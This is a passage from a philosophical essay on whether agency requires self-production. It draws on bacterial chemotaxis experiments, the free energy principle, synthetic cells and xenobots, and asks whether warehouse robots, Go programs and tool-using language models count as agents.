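The parcel robot illustrates the first of these. If we draw the boundary around the robot, its upkeep is self-maintenance. If we draw it around the control program, the wheels are part of the environment, and their upkeep is just another job. If we draw it around the company's whole fleet, replacing a broken robot is self-maintenance too.

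Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work. The argument's main weakness is that they change the conditions they take from Barandiaran and colleagues, who required a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings and to have norms that arise from its own organization. Abel and colleagues require only a boundary and a goal, which an observer can supply. Barandiaran and colleagues could agree that a thermostat has many possible boundaries and goals, and take this as a reason to deny that it is an agent.

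That reply is strongest for a bacterium, whose parts depend on one another whatever an observer chooses to count. The observer must still choose a time scale and a level of detail, since closure depends on both. But the examples Abel and colleagues give don't show that the choice of frame is "arbitrary", as they call it. They themselves suggest that one might prefer frames that predict or explain more, and a model of the parcel robot that leaves out parcels would predict badly once the company offered free replacements.

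### The free energy principle

All these definitions start from goals or choices. The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, starts from the fact that some things persist. A fish has to stay in water and keep its body chemistry within limits, so out of all the states it could be in, we find it in only a few. According to the principle, organisms stay in their expected states by acting so as to minimize a quantity called free energy:

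$$F = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)$$

The first term, called surprisal, measures how improbable a sensory input $o$ is for a system of that kind. The second measures the gap between the system's estimate, $q$, of the hidden causes $s$ of its input and the best possible estimate. This gap is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal, and a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps surprisal low. It can reduce free energy by improving its estimates or by acting to change its input.

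The formula contains no reward. Suppose a robot's battery is usually well charged, so a reading in the normal range has a probability of 0.9 and a surprisal of about 0.1. A nearly empty battery has a probability of 0.01 and a surprisal of about 4.6. Driving to the charger lowers the surprisal. The robot's usual state, being charged, takes the place of a goal, and the robot maintains itself by returning to that state.

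The principle therefore seems to include the self-maintenance that the other definitions leave out, but it applies very broadly. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), who defend its use in *The Problem of Meaning*, accept that it also fits swinging pendulums and the Watt governor, a device that steadies the speed of a steam engine. Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Life*, report the worry that, without further constraints, everything might count as a system. They also see an advantage in this breadth, since it allows societies, people and the cells in their bodies all to be agents at once.

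Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, objects that the principle does not distinguish a mechanism that keeps something steady from an agent that produces itself. Her main example is the control centre of the British electricity grid, which adjusts prices and calls on reserve power stations to hold the grid at a constant 400 kilovolts. The centre runs on electricity and its backup generators would eventually run out, so it depends to some extent on keeping the grid working. But a blackout would leave its silicon and copper intact, whereas a bacterium without energy falls apart.

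According to the free energy principle, the centre, a pendulum and a bacterium all return to their usual states after a disturbance. Nave concludes that the principle's supporters must say either that talk of goals is only a useful way of describing things or that pendulums have goals too.

Kiverstein and colleagues distinguish "mere" from "adaptive" active inference. A pendulum performs mere active inference because one can describe it as if it were estimating the state of another pendulum linked to it, but it cannot actively change its relation to its surroundings. Adaptive active inference means selecting actions that minimize expected future free energy. They cite a simulated bacterium that learned to swim towards food in this way.

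This deals with the pendulum but not with Nave's main objection, because a simulated bacterium makes none of its own parts. The control centre might also qualify, since Nave describes it as forecasting demand and acting in advance. Nave is right that persistence is not self-production, but this counts against the principle as a theory of agency only if agency requires self-production, and her objection cannot settle whether it does.

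Critics also dispute the mathematics of the free energy principle. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss an argument by Miguel Aguilera and others that its assumptions hold only for systems that interact symmetrically with their environment. If so, the principle could not describe an agent that is the source of its own interactions, which is one of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions. Other critics say the principle cannot capture organisms whose history takes them into new kinds of order, as when a caterpillar becomes a moth. Kiverstein and colleagues think this second objection could be answered by appealing to systems that never settle into any one of their usual states, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet built the models to show this.

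### Surviving as a means and surviving as a norm

An engineer could make survival a robot's goal by giving it a reward of 1 for each hour it stays in working order. By Kenton's test, the robot would then value its working order for its own sake, rather than as a means of delivering parcels. If the objective counted only this robot's hours, offering an instant replacement would not change this.

This is still not enough for those who derive norms from self-production, because, they say, a bacterium's norm comes from the way it exists, while the robot's goal of survival comes from a line in its program. To see the difference, suppose a mutation makes a bacterium swim away from food. It starves, and on the organizational account it has failed, because its swimming no longer helps to maintain the organization that produces it. If the engineer changes the robot's reward from 1 to −1 for each working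 hour, and the robot then drives into a canal, it has succeeded by its new objective.

In the formal definitions, the objective is the only standard of success. If an observer inferred the mutant's goal from its behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues do with their triangle, the best hypothesis might be that it seeks places without food, and starvation would then count as a side effect of success. An observer can use the definitions to tell whether a system keeps itself going as a means or for its own sake, but not whether the goal of survival comes from self-production, because the definitions don't cover what makes the system's parts.

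Organisms don't always preserve themselves for their own sake. A worker bee that dies when she stings resembles a replaceable robot more than a robot whose goal is survival, since the colony lives on and raises more workers. Robots can also fail, just as bacteria can. A robot that drops a parcel in the canal has failed to deliver it, even if an engineer set its objective and could change it tomorrow.

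## Do action and self-production come apart in cells and living machines?

Formal definitions leave out what produces a system's parts, but biologists can study how action and self-production are related in living cells by disabling one and observing the effect on the other. Bacteria are well suited to this because they produce themselves and steer towards food, and researchers can remove single genes from them.

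### Swimming towards useless food

Chemotaxis is movement towards or away from chemicals. In the 1960s, many biologists thought that bacteria found food by sensing the energy they got from it, which would have tied their steering directly to metabolism. The American biochemist Julius Adler tested this idea in "Chemoreceptors in Bacteria" (1969). Lecuit's lecture slides, *Cellular Motility*, reproduce much of the paper.

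Adler filled a thin glass tube with a chemical solution and put it into a liquid full of *E. coli*. After an hour he took the tube out, rinsed the outside and spread the contents on a plate. Each live bacterium grew into a visible colony, so he counted the colonies the next day to find how many bacteria had swum in. About 3,000 bacteria entered even when the tube held no attractant, and he subtracted these from his results.

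Some foods did not attract the bacteria. Glucose drew in as many as 187,000 of them, but glycerol drew in no more than the usual 3,000, although *E. coli* can live on glycerol alone. The bacteria convert the amino acid serine into pyruvate, which they readily burn, but of the two only serine attracted them. If they had been sensing energy, pyruvate should have attracted them too.

Bacteria that could not metabolize the sugar galactose also swam strongly towards it. One mutant strain had faults in three genes needed to metabolize galactose, and another lacked those genes altogether. Adler had purified the galactose, so traces of glucose are an unlikely explanation. Other mutants metabolized a chemical normally but did not swim towards it. Adler concluded that bacteria detect the attractants themselves, using what he called chemoreceptors, and that extensive metabolism of a chemical is neither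 necessary nor sufficient for attraction.

The galactose mutants keep following a chemical that they cannot use as food. But they still needed energy from metabolism to swim, and Adler had grown them on another sugar, mannose. His experiment shows that bacteria can steer towards a chemical without metabolizing it, but not that they can act without producing themselves.

### Steering by metabolism

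Later experiments complicated Adler's conclusion. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, distinguish three arrangements:

- *Metabolism-independent:* the current state of the metabolism has no short-term effect on steering.
- *Metabolism-dependent:* the metabolism influences the pathway that connects the sensors to the flagella.
- *Metabolism-based:* the metabolism controls movement directly, with no separate sensors.

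The bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* mostly fits the second description. If researchers block its metabolism of one attractant, it stops responding to that attractant but still responds to others. Even *E. coli* is a less clear case than Adler thought. Another group saw it swim towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those he had tested, and it can still perform chemotaxis without most of its usual signalling pathway. Egbert and colleagues cite this as a sign that *E. coli* may have at least two mechanisms.

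They then built a computer model of the metabolism-based arrangement. The simulated cell's whole metabolism comes down to one reaction:

$$M + E \xrightarrow{\;C\;} C + W$$

The cell takes in a material $M$ and an energy source $E$, and turns them into a catalyst $C$ and waste $W$. The $C$ above the arrow means the catalyst speeds up its own production. The catalyst also breaks down over time, so a cell that runs out of $M$ or $E$ eventually has none left.

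At each step the cell either runs in a straight line or tumbles, which points it in a random new direction. The chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of $C$. A hungry cell contains little $C$, so it mostly runs. A well-fed cell tumbles so often that it hardly moves. Cells therefore collect where they can feed, although they have no sensor for food.

Egbert and colleagues released 100 of these cells, which gathered around a source of $M$ and $E$. Spreading a second kind of food everywhere stopped the cells from gathering, because they already had enough wherever they were. A chemical that blocked the use of one food removed the attraction to that food only, and a chemical that blocked the whole metabolism repelled the cells. In another run, the cells could use a food only after picking up a missing ingredient elsewhere, and the food attracted only the cells that had picked it up.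 When two resources and a poison were distributed differently, the cells gathered where the combination suited their metabolism, rather than where either resource was most plentiful.

The model is a proof of concept rather than a description of any real bacterium. It does not show that action depends on self-production, even though the process that makes the cell also steers it. Egbert and colleagues note that $C$ does not strictly need to catalyze its own production for chemotaxis to occur, and that a simpler reaction would produce much of the same behaviour. The strategy needs some internal quantity that rises when conditions are good. A solar-powered robot could use its battery voltage in the same way, driving straight when the voltage was low and turning on the spot when it was high. It would tend to end up in sunny places without making any of its parts.

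### What a separate sensor is for

A dedicated sensor lets a cell respond to food before the food has otherwise affected it. Adler's bacteria responded to glucose at less than a tenth of a milligram per litre. *E. coli* also compares the present concentration with the recent past and keeps swimming straight while the concentration rises, so it can climb a gradient instead of wandering until it finds food. But the cell may follow a chemical it cannot use, as the galactose mutants do.

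By contrast, a cell that steers by its metabolism can respond to any food or poison that affects that metabolism, including one its ancestors never met, and it isn't drawn to food it cannot use. But it responds only after the effect has begun, which may be too late if a poison acts fast. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, modelled basic versions of both arrangements and found that each fails to prolong survival in certain situations, but that a simple switching mechanism was enough to combine them.

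Even a sensor that works independently of the metabolism is part of a self-producing cell. As Egbert and colleagues point out, the metabolism makes the sensors, the signalling pathway and the flagella. The sensors are therefore independent of it only in the short term. While a bacterium swims up a gradient, its receptors work the same way however well its metabolism is running. Over a longer period, the cell has to build those receptors, and a growing population has to build more.

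In an ordinary bacterium, the receptors also lead the cell to food that it uses to make more receptors, so they belong to the closed network of parts that maintain one another. The galactose mutants make the galactose receptor, but it doesn't help maintain them, because they gain nothing from moving toward galactose.

### Growth without steering

The reverse also happens in *E. coli*, which can produce itself in a laboratory dish without chemotaxis. In "Nonchemotactic Mutants of *Escherichia coli*" (1967), John Armstrong, Adler and Margaret Dahl describe 40 mutants that swim but do not steer towards chemicals. The one they studied most closely ignored oxygen, glucose and several amino acids and swam at random, yet it grew at a normal rate. On some accounts, such a cell still has agency, since Moreno and Mossio count even pumping ions across a membrane as a very simple action.

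Chemists have made simpler things that grow and multiply. In *Self-reproduction as an autonomous process of growth and reorganization*, Katla, Lin and Pérez-Mercader (2025) describe making vesicles, which are tiny hollow spheres, without any biological molecules. They mixed a water-soluble polymer with a catalyst and small molecules that can attach to the polymer's end. Under green light, which activates the catalyst, each polymer grew a water-repelling tail. The tails made the polymers cluster together in water, and as the tails lengthened, the clusters grew into vesicles one or two thousandths of a millimetre across.

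The reaction continued inside the vesicles, so their walls thickened and became crowded. According to Katla and colleagues, the crowding squeezed some of the shorter molecules into the water, where they clustered again and grew into new vesicles. Tail length varied from one generation to the next, which gave the vesicles a loose form of inheritance.

To check that new vesicles came from old ones, the researchers passed the mixture through a fine filter. The vesicles caught by the filter multiplied over 12 hours under light, while none appeared in the liquid that had passed through. However, another test showed that the filter also removed the catalyst, which weakens this control because the liquid may have produced no vesicles partly for that reason. Better evidence is that 94% of the new vesicles contained the catalyst. The amount in the mixture was fixed, so they presumably got it from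 the older vesicles.

Katla and colleagues call the vesicles autopoietic. Unlike a candle flame, the vesicles build their own walls from the products of a reaction inside them. But they don't make their catalyst, so a fixed supply is shared among more and more vesicles. They therefore don't count as self-producing by the definition used here. They are clearer evidence that a system can reproduce without agency than that it can produce itself without agency.

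The vesicles probably lack agency, because the process that Katla and colleagues describe gives them no way to seek fresh material or prepare for a shortage. However, the researchers did not test for anticipatory control, which responds to what is likely to happen rather than only to what has happened.

The SpudCell, a more elaborate synthetic cell, raises the same question about reproduction. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Say They’ve Made Cells That Feed, Grow and Reproduce* describes a preprint from Kate Adamala's team at the University of Minnesota on cells that can feed, grow, multiply and compete for food. DNA controls their growth and division, a link that nobody had achieved before, according to an outside researcher in Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*. But BBC Science Focus' *This synthetic cell is a ‘meaningful’ step towards building life from scratch* reports that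 the cells break down after roughly five rounds of division even with outside support, so they can't yet keep producing themselves.

### Four conditions for life and agency

The judgement that the vesicles lack anticipatory control comes from López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, who separate four conditions that people often treat as one:

- *Autonomy:* the system regenerates the constraints on which it depends, while taking in matter and energy from outside.
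- *Goal-directedness:* the system's organization favours changes that keep it viable.
- *Agency:* the system adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, using an internal organization that it makes and maintains.
- *Open-endedness:* the system can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as success for it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson start from a diagram of a cell that makes its own parts, carries revisable instructions for making them, and converts outside signals into internal signals and then into responses. They then delete relations from the diagram. When they remove sensing and response, the system still makes itself, so it is autonomous but not an agent. Further deletions leave a chain of reactions in which earlier products affect later ones, which gives the system a kind of memory without autonomy.

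One diagram ranks below another only if the second keeps every relation in the first, so two diagrams that keep different relations may not be ranked relative to each other. López-Díaz and Gershenson stress that evolution does not have to move up through this ranking.

Their framework allows self-production without agency. It doesn't allow agency without self-production along the biological route they describe, because they define agency there as something added to autonomy. They say a thermostat isn't an agent because people chose its sensors and its target. In their view, a non-living system could be an agent, but only if it regenerated itself in a comparable way. This requirement comes from their definition and not from a finding about cells, so it can't show that agency requires self-production.

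### Which measures have been tested?

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose six measures to make these distinctions testable:

| Measure | What it estimates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic closure index | How many of the parts that link signals to responses the system maintains itself | Proposed |
| Measurement–control complementarity | How well sensing predicts later action, and action predicts later sensing | Proposed |
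| Anticipatory modulation index | Whether actions depend on internal states that concern future viability | Proposed |
| Affordance reconstruction rate | How often the system gains new, useful links between sensing and action | Proposed |
| Syntactic open-endedness | Whether the system keeps producing novelty beyond what a fixed description could generate | Developed and tested in separate work |
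| Viability-corrected skill acquisition | How efficiently the system learns while staying viable | Proposed |

Goal-directedness has no index of its own. Syntactic open-endedness is the only measure they describe as already tested, and they say it does not measure agency by itself.

The semantic closure index is the one most relevant to self-production. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\mathrm{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\,m_i\,f_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

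Here $W_i$ is the importance of part $i$ to the system's viability. The value of $m_i$ is 1 if processes inside the system maintain the part, and $f_i$ is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the link between sensing and action. Each is otherwise 0. Suppose a cell depends on a receptor with weight 2, and on a signalling protein and a motor with weight 1 each. If the cell maintains all three, it scores 1. If chemists have to keep supplying the receptor, the cell scores 0.5. A robot whose parts all come from outside scores 0, however well it senses and moves.

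To test for anticipation, researchers would first check whether a system's internal states improve predictions of its behaviour or future viability, then disturb those states. For example, the slime mould *Physarum* is a large single cell that coordinates its movement without nerves, apparently with the help of rhythmic changes in calcium. If disturbing this rhythm made its behaviour less adaptive while its surroundings offered the same cues, that would be evidence of anticipatory control. Comparable damage that left the rhythm intact should not have the same effect.

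López-Díaz and Gershenson require the first three measures together as evidence of agency. A factory-made robot would fail on the first even if it scored well on the other two. The combined profile therefore cannot settle whether agency requires self-production. The separate scores would be more useful because they could show how often anticipation occurs in systems that do not maintain their own sensors.

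López-Díaz and Gershenson give expected rather than measured scores for vesicles, slime moulds and xenobots. They also say the measures would be too permissive if the vesicles scored as strongly agentive. That is a reasonable way to calibrate a new measure, but it would make a low score weak evidence that the vesicles lack agency, because the researchers had already assumed that they do.

### Xenobots

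Xenobots are small moving structures that researchers build from living frog cells. The researchers choose the cells and how to combine them but do not program each movement. The cells organize themselves and coordinate through mechanical and electrical signals. López-Díaz and Gershenson call such structures candidate "neomachines", meaning constructed systems that partly produce the organization linking their sensing to their action.

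They use xenobots to test their framework, not to prove that machines can be agents. A xenobot that restored its shape after damage might count as goal-directed. It would come closer to agency if its present actions depended on anticipatory organization that the xenobot itself maintained. The main experimental question is whether it can repair or rebuild the links between sensing and action when something unfamiliar disturbs them.

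Each cell in a xenobot maintains itself and makes many of its own parts, but the cluster as a whole might not make new cells to replace those that die. A group, such as a firm, does not produce itself merely because its members do. If a cluster that didn't replace its cells still acted as a unit, it would be acting without producing itself as a whole. This would be an intermediate case, but we could learn less from it about robots made of non-living parts, because every part of a xenobot that does any work is alive.

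### From a bacterium to a machine

If the galactose mutants act when they swim towards galactose, self-production does not have to guide each action as it happens. This seems to conflict with Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency, which requires regulation to involve the system as a whole rather than a separate controller with a fixed norm. A receptor pathway that does not respond to the metabolism looks a lot like a separate controller. Barandiaran and colleagues could deny that the mutants act, but ordinary *E. coli* presumably uses the same pathway to find galactose that it can eat, so they would also have to deny that much of its food-seeking is action.

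They could reply that the bacterium makes its controller and a robot does not. But suppose chemists gave a bacterium a working receptor that another cell had made. The bacterium would steer normally until the receptor wore out, and it's hard to believe that it would begin to act only once it had made a replacement. So a system doesn't seem to need to have made a sensor itself in order to act with it.

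The argument gets weaker if one extends it by replacing the flagella, then the enzymes and the membrane, with durable factory-made parts, even if the behaviour stays the same and the last version seems to act as much as the first. After the first replacement, the bacterium still needs food to maintain the rest of itself, so its swimming can succeed or fail at meeting that need. Once no part needs renewal, that standard may no longer apply. The experiments show that the mechanism of steering can work separately from metabolism, but not that a norm can exist without self-production.

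Sperm are a more extreme natural case, and Lecuit lists them among the cells that steer by cues in their surroundings. A mature sperm makes hardly any new protein and neither grows nor divides. It relies mostly on parts it made before it matured, yet it can swim towards an egg. If this is action, a cell can act after it has largely stopped producing itself.

A defender of the link between action and self-production could reply that a sperm is still precarious, since it soon dies when its energy runs out. But the robot that keeps its only program in volatile memory is precarious too, although it makes none of its parts, so precariousness would not exclude it.

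## Do today's robots and language models count as agents?

The robot that keeps its only program in volatile memory is a thought experiment. Most machines that people now call agents are less precarious, because their programs exist in several copies and survive being switched off. Three examples bring out the differences between the rival accounts of agency:

- *A warehouse robot* carries shelves to the people who pack orders. Its software plans a route, steers around obstacles and sends the robot to a charger when the battery runs low.
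- *A game-playing program* has learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with a reward for each win. Before each move, it simulates how the game might continue.
- *A language model with tools* gets an instruction, such as to find and fix a fault in a large program. It then works for hours, searching files, running code and reading the results, and nobody tells it what to do at each step.

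None of the three machines makes its own parts, so none of them acts if acting requires self-production. Under the other accounts, the answer depends on how each machine works.

According to Barandiaran and colleagues, people call a robot an agent only because its body holds together and moves as a unit, and because the robot as a whole does something that a designer or observer finds useful. Much the same is true of a clock, which they do not count as an individual. Unlike a clock, the warehouse robot drives to its charger, but a flat battery would not destroy it.

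### The case against language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) test language models such as ChatGPT against the same three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. They first explain how such a model works, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as their main example.

GPT-3 splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. It represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers that reflect how the token relates to others. Then 96 blocks of calculation adjust these lists according to how the tokens in this particular text relate to one another. The model then assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The computer draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

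These calculations depend on about 175 billion other numbers, called the model's parameters. Training sets the parameters, and they don't change while the model runs, so the text is the only trace of earlier steps. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

They conclude that a language model does not meet the individuality condition, because it neither produces nor sustains itself and its own activity does not directly affect it. They also find it hard to say whether the system is the text that passes through, the fixed set of calculations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

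The model does not meet the normativity condition either, because it is not at risk if it answers badly. Its standard of success comes from a loss function, a measure of error that engineers chose and that training reduced. As further evidence, Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model can often find the mistakes in its own answer when asked, but does not notice them unprompted.

They think language models partly meet the asymmetry condition. A model does nothing until it gets a prompt, and its fixed parameters then determine the probability of each possible output. But each output becomes part of the next input, so the model helps create the conditions it responds to. This matters more when engineers add memory, planning procedures, self-checking, tools or other models to work with.

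The evidence from behaviour is the weakest part of this case. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe "reasoning" models with self-checking built in. A language model with tools can also run its code, get an error message and try something else without anyone asking it to. A bacterium also relies on outside signals to detect that the sugar is running out, so calling the error message an outside prompt doesn't set the model apart. The case about norms therefore has to rest on precariousness, where it is stronger because the model's existence doesn't depend on whether it fixes the error.

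The point about individuality also needs some adjustment for a model that works for hours, because the system could include the notes the model writes and the program that feeds them back to it. The model's activity affects this larger system, since a note from the first hour can change what happens in the tenth. But the notes do not keep the computer running, and the system would last just as long if they were useless. A program that had to pay for its own computing would come closer to meeting the condition.

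### What language models might be instead

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish actions from operations. An operation is defined from outside, as a sequence of events that someone can interpret as leading to some end state, whereas an action is defined by the agent that performs it. They use "task" as a neutral word for what either a person or a machine might do, so a translator and a language model that translate the same letter both complete the task, but only the translator acts.

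They classify language models as automata, which can carry out long sequences of operations without human help but cannot set their own norms. They call a language model an "interlocutor automaton" because it can hold a conversation and because it stands between its users and the enormous body of writing it was trained on. They also call it a "library-that-talks".

A language model without purposes can seem purposeful partly because people wrote its training texts for their own purposes, which shaped how they wrote. Someone writing a recipe, for example, puts the steps in order so that readers can make the dish. A model trained on such texts produces output with the same structure, and further training keeps that output within limits that people accept. Users also contribute by treating the machine as a partner, much as someone might hold an imaginary conversation with an absent friend. Their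 experience of conversation is genuine, although only the user is an agent.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described language models as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros think the opposite is true and call them collective intelligence without agency.

### Learning what an output leads to

Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) bases agency on how a system learns. Butlin compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Both kinds of program learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, which is enough to meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, but Butlin counts only reinforcement learning systems as agents.

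The reason is that reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning what it makes possible later. Suppose a program learns to label X-ray images. Its label for one image doesn't affect which image comes next, so it only learns to give better answers to individual inputs. When a program learns to play Go, each move changes the positions it will face, so it can learn to give up some stones now because this tends to lead to a win fifty moves later. As Butlin puts it, such systems exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs.

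The game-playing program is therefore an agent by Butlin's standard. The language model is a harder case because its training has several stages. At first it learns to predict the next word of existing texts, and its predictions don't change the text that follows. This stage resembles the X-ray program's training. In later stages, developers often use reinforcement learning to reward whole answers or chains of reasoning, in which each word the model produces affects what follows. By Butlin's standard, a language model might therefore become an agent partway through its training.

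Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that engineers choose the reward just as they choose the loss function. But since people set the standard for both the Go program and the X-ray program, this doesn't remove the difference between them. Butlin's argument gives good reason to think that some artificial systems pursue results rather than merely respond to inputs, but much weaker reason to think that anything is at stake for them.

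*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines an agent by its ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, that is, to predict what would happen if it did one thing or another. The Go program does this when it simulates continuations. The warehouse robot arguably does it too when it compares two routes, even if engineers wrote its route planner by hand and it has learned nothing.

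### Agency in five dimensions

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks no single criterion is enough and describes each system by a profile with five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness:* the system seeks or maintains certain states in many situations, despite disturbances. At a higher level, it works out the value of possible outcomes rather than relying on habits.
- *Autonomy:* the system can start behaving without someone's intervention. At a higher level, its behaviour depends more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
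- *Efficacy:* the system affects the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning:* the system makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period, and it has learned that one outcome can be useful for reaching another.
- *Intentionality:* the system acts for reasons. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and then endorse or revise them, is enough for this.

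Dung treats some goal-directedness as necessary for the other four dimensions. A robot that moved at random might start by itself and knock things over, but it would not be an agent. The other four can vary independently. For example, people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have very little efficacy but score highly on everything else.

One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many systems therefore can't be ranked against each other. The Go program probably plans further ahead than the warehouse robot, but it changes only a virtual board while the robot moves real shelves, so neither has more agency overall.

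Dung says that a language model without additions lacks both autonomy and efficacy, because it runs only when prompted and produces only text, which a person then has to act on. A model with tools, however, can affect the world directly, at least the part of it inside computers, for example by deleting files. It still needs an instruction to start, but may then work for hours without another.

Dung and Butlin disagree about whether some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons. In later work that Dung discusses, Butlin argues that they do, because they represent what their actions lead to and how valuable the results are. Dung replies that this is only the higher form of goal-directedness. The human brain may make similar calculations to control a movement, even though the person can't reflect on them, and Dung doubts that these count as the person's reasons. So the Go program may act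 for reasons on Butlin's view but probably not on Dung's.

The table applies these accounts to the three machines, including some cases that their authors did not discuss.

| Account | Warehouse robot | Game-playing program | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must produce themselves | No: other machines and people make and repair it | No: people built it and maintain its computer | No: people trained it and maintain its computers |
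| Three conditions (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No: its targets come from its designers, and it survives a flat battery | No: its existence does not depend on winning | No: it is partly a source of its interactions but has no norms of its own |
| Purpose as feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Yes: it corrects its course towards a shelf | Yes: it adjusts its play to its opponent's moves in order to win | Yes, when it checks its results against the instruction and corrects them |
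| Learned instrumental value (Butlin) | Only if it learned its behaviour through rewards | Yes: it learned to value moves for what they lead to | Probably, if its training rewarded results over many steps |
| Five dimensions (Dung) | Yes: it has a goal and high efficacy | Yes: it has a goal and plans, but has low efficacy | Yes: it has a goal and more efficacy than a chatbot, but may not act for reasons |

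All three machines count as agents in the rows for Dung and for feedback, partly because those accounts have few requirements. Dung follows Dennett in attributing a goal to a system wherever doing so is useful. He also assumes from the start that artificial agents are possible, because an account that excluded them could not describe how they differ. That is a fair reason for wanting such a profile, but it is not an argument against the view that agents must produce themselves.

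Dung argues that if agency needed biological material, a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a human being would not be an agent, which he finds implausible. His opponents can answer that to function exactly like a human being, the machine would also have to keep rebuilding its own body.

### Does the length of a task matter?

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by themselves. In May 2026, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, not that it runs for 16 hours itself. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

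The result is relevant because long tasks leave more room for mistakes. If each step goes right 98% of the time and nobody can repair a mistake, a 34-step task succeeds only about half the time. A system that completes long tasks must therefore make very few mistakes or correct many of them. Barandiaran and Almendros say it is too early to judge whether language models can operate "as if" they were genuine agents. A 16-hour horizon is considerable evidence that they can, at least on the kinds of task METR uses, and it suggests a fairly high score for planning on Dung's account.

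Completing a very long task doesn't show that a system acts. An autopilot can hold a ship on course for a week, which would also take human helmsmen a week, but most people would hesitate to call it an agent on that basis. *E. coli* often swims for only about a second before it tumbles. If the bacterium acts and the autopilot does not, a long duration is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. Someone who thinks agents need norms of their own will ask whether the result matters to the system, and a 16-hour task doesn't settle that any more than a one-minute task does.

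### Moral and legal agents

Even if an AI system is an agent, there is a further question about what type of agent it is. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes types along three dimensions:

- *Nature:* agency may be moral or legal. Moral agency concerns an agent's inner motives, especially its intentions. Legal agency is the ability of a legal person to create, change or end rights and duties through what it does.
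- *Mode:* the agent may be an individual or a collective.
- *Locus:* the agent may be human or non-human. A group of people considered simply as people is human, while a corporation is non-human.

These choices give eight combinations. Fourie calls three of them conventional: the individual human as a moral agent, the individual human as a legal agent, and the corporation as a collective, non-human legal agent. Three others are contested, such as a nation that bears moral responsibility for an atrocity. He calls the remaining two, individual non-human moral agents and individual non-human legal agents, controversial. A single AI system would belong in this last group.

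Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the high standard for moral agency. He wants to consider legal agency separately, partly because of recent incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorized. Legal agency is narrower than legal personhood, since a newborn baby is a legal person with rights but cannot sign a contract.

The typology has little bearing on whether agents must produce themselves. A corporation can sign a contract because the law allows it to, whether or not it makes its own parts. A parliament could make the warehouse robot a legal agent without changing the robot, and a biologist could accept that law and still deny that the robot acts.

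The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Fourie mentions animals under both collective and individual legal agency. A programmer and a language model working closely together would presumably count as a non-human collective, even though the programmer is human.

### Agents that include people

Tomczyk (2024) argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that a person and a machine can form an autonomous agent together even if the machine alone is not one. She starts from the extended mind thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, according to which a person and a device form a single cognitive system if each continually affects the other. For example, a programmer edits the code that a language model suggests, the model's next suggestions depend on those edits, and the new suggestions change what the programmer decides to build.

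Tomczyk argues that the pair as a whole meets the three conditions for agency, because it forms a distinct system, is the source of its own activity and pursues something of value. She accepts that the person supplies the intention and the motive, but thinks it doesn't matter which part of the system meets the conditions.

Barandiaran and Almendros describe a similar partnership between a writer and software that keeps suggesting the next words. The writer may accept a sentence as her own without having written it. They call this "midtended" agency because the intention forms partly between the writer and the machine, but they still treat the writer as the autonomous agent.

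If it doesn't matter which part meets the conditions, it is hard to know where the system ends. A potter and a lump of clay also affect each other continually. Tomczyk partly leaves the boundary to the observer, following Fred Cummins. He returned to the example of a kitten that is passive while its mother keeps it warm, and pointed out that if we count the cat and kitten as one system, the activity comes from inside it. But Barandiaran and colleagues introduced the individuality condition to exclude boundaries drawn to suit an observer.

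Tomczyk's similar case for groups faces an objection from the systems theorist John Mingers. A group does not produce its members, and Mingers points out that they can also leave it or belong to several groups at once, so they can hardly form its boundary. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating communications, not people, as the parts of a social system. In a firm, for example, an email about a late delivery leads to a meeting, which leads to more emails. Stafford Beer claimed that firms produce themselves, which would require components of this kind. But Mingers objects that Luhmann doesn't adequately explain how communications arise from the people who take part in them.

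Tomczyk also draws on the philosopher Dave Elder-Vass, who argues that groups have causal powers that their members lack. For instance, a queue can make a newcomer go to the back, which no one in it could do alone. But she admits that it is hard to say what a queue's goal is, so having such a power is not enough to make a group an agent.

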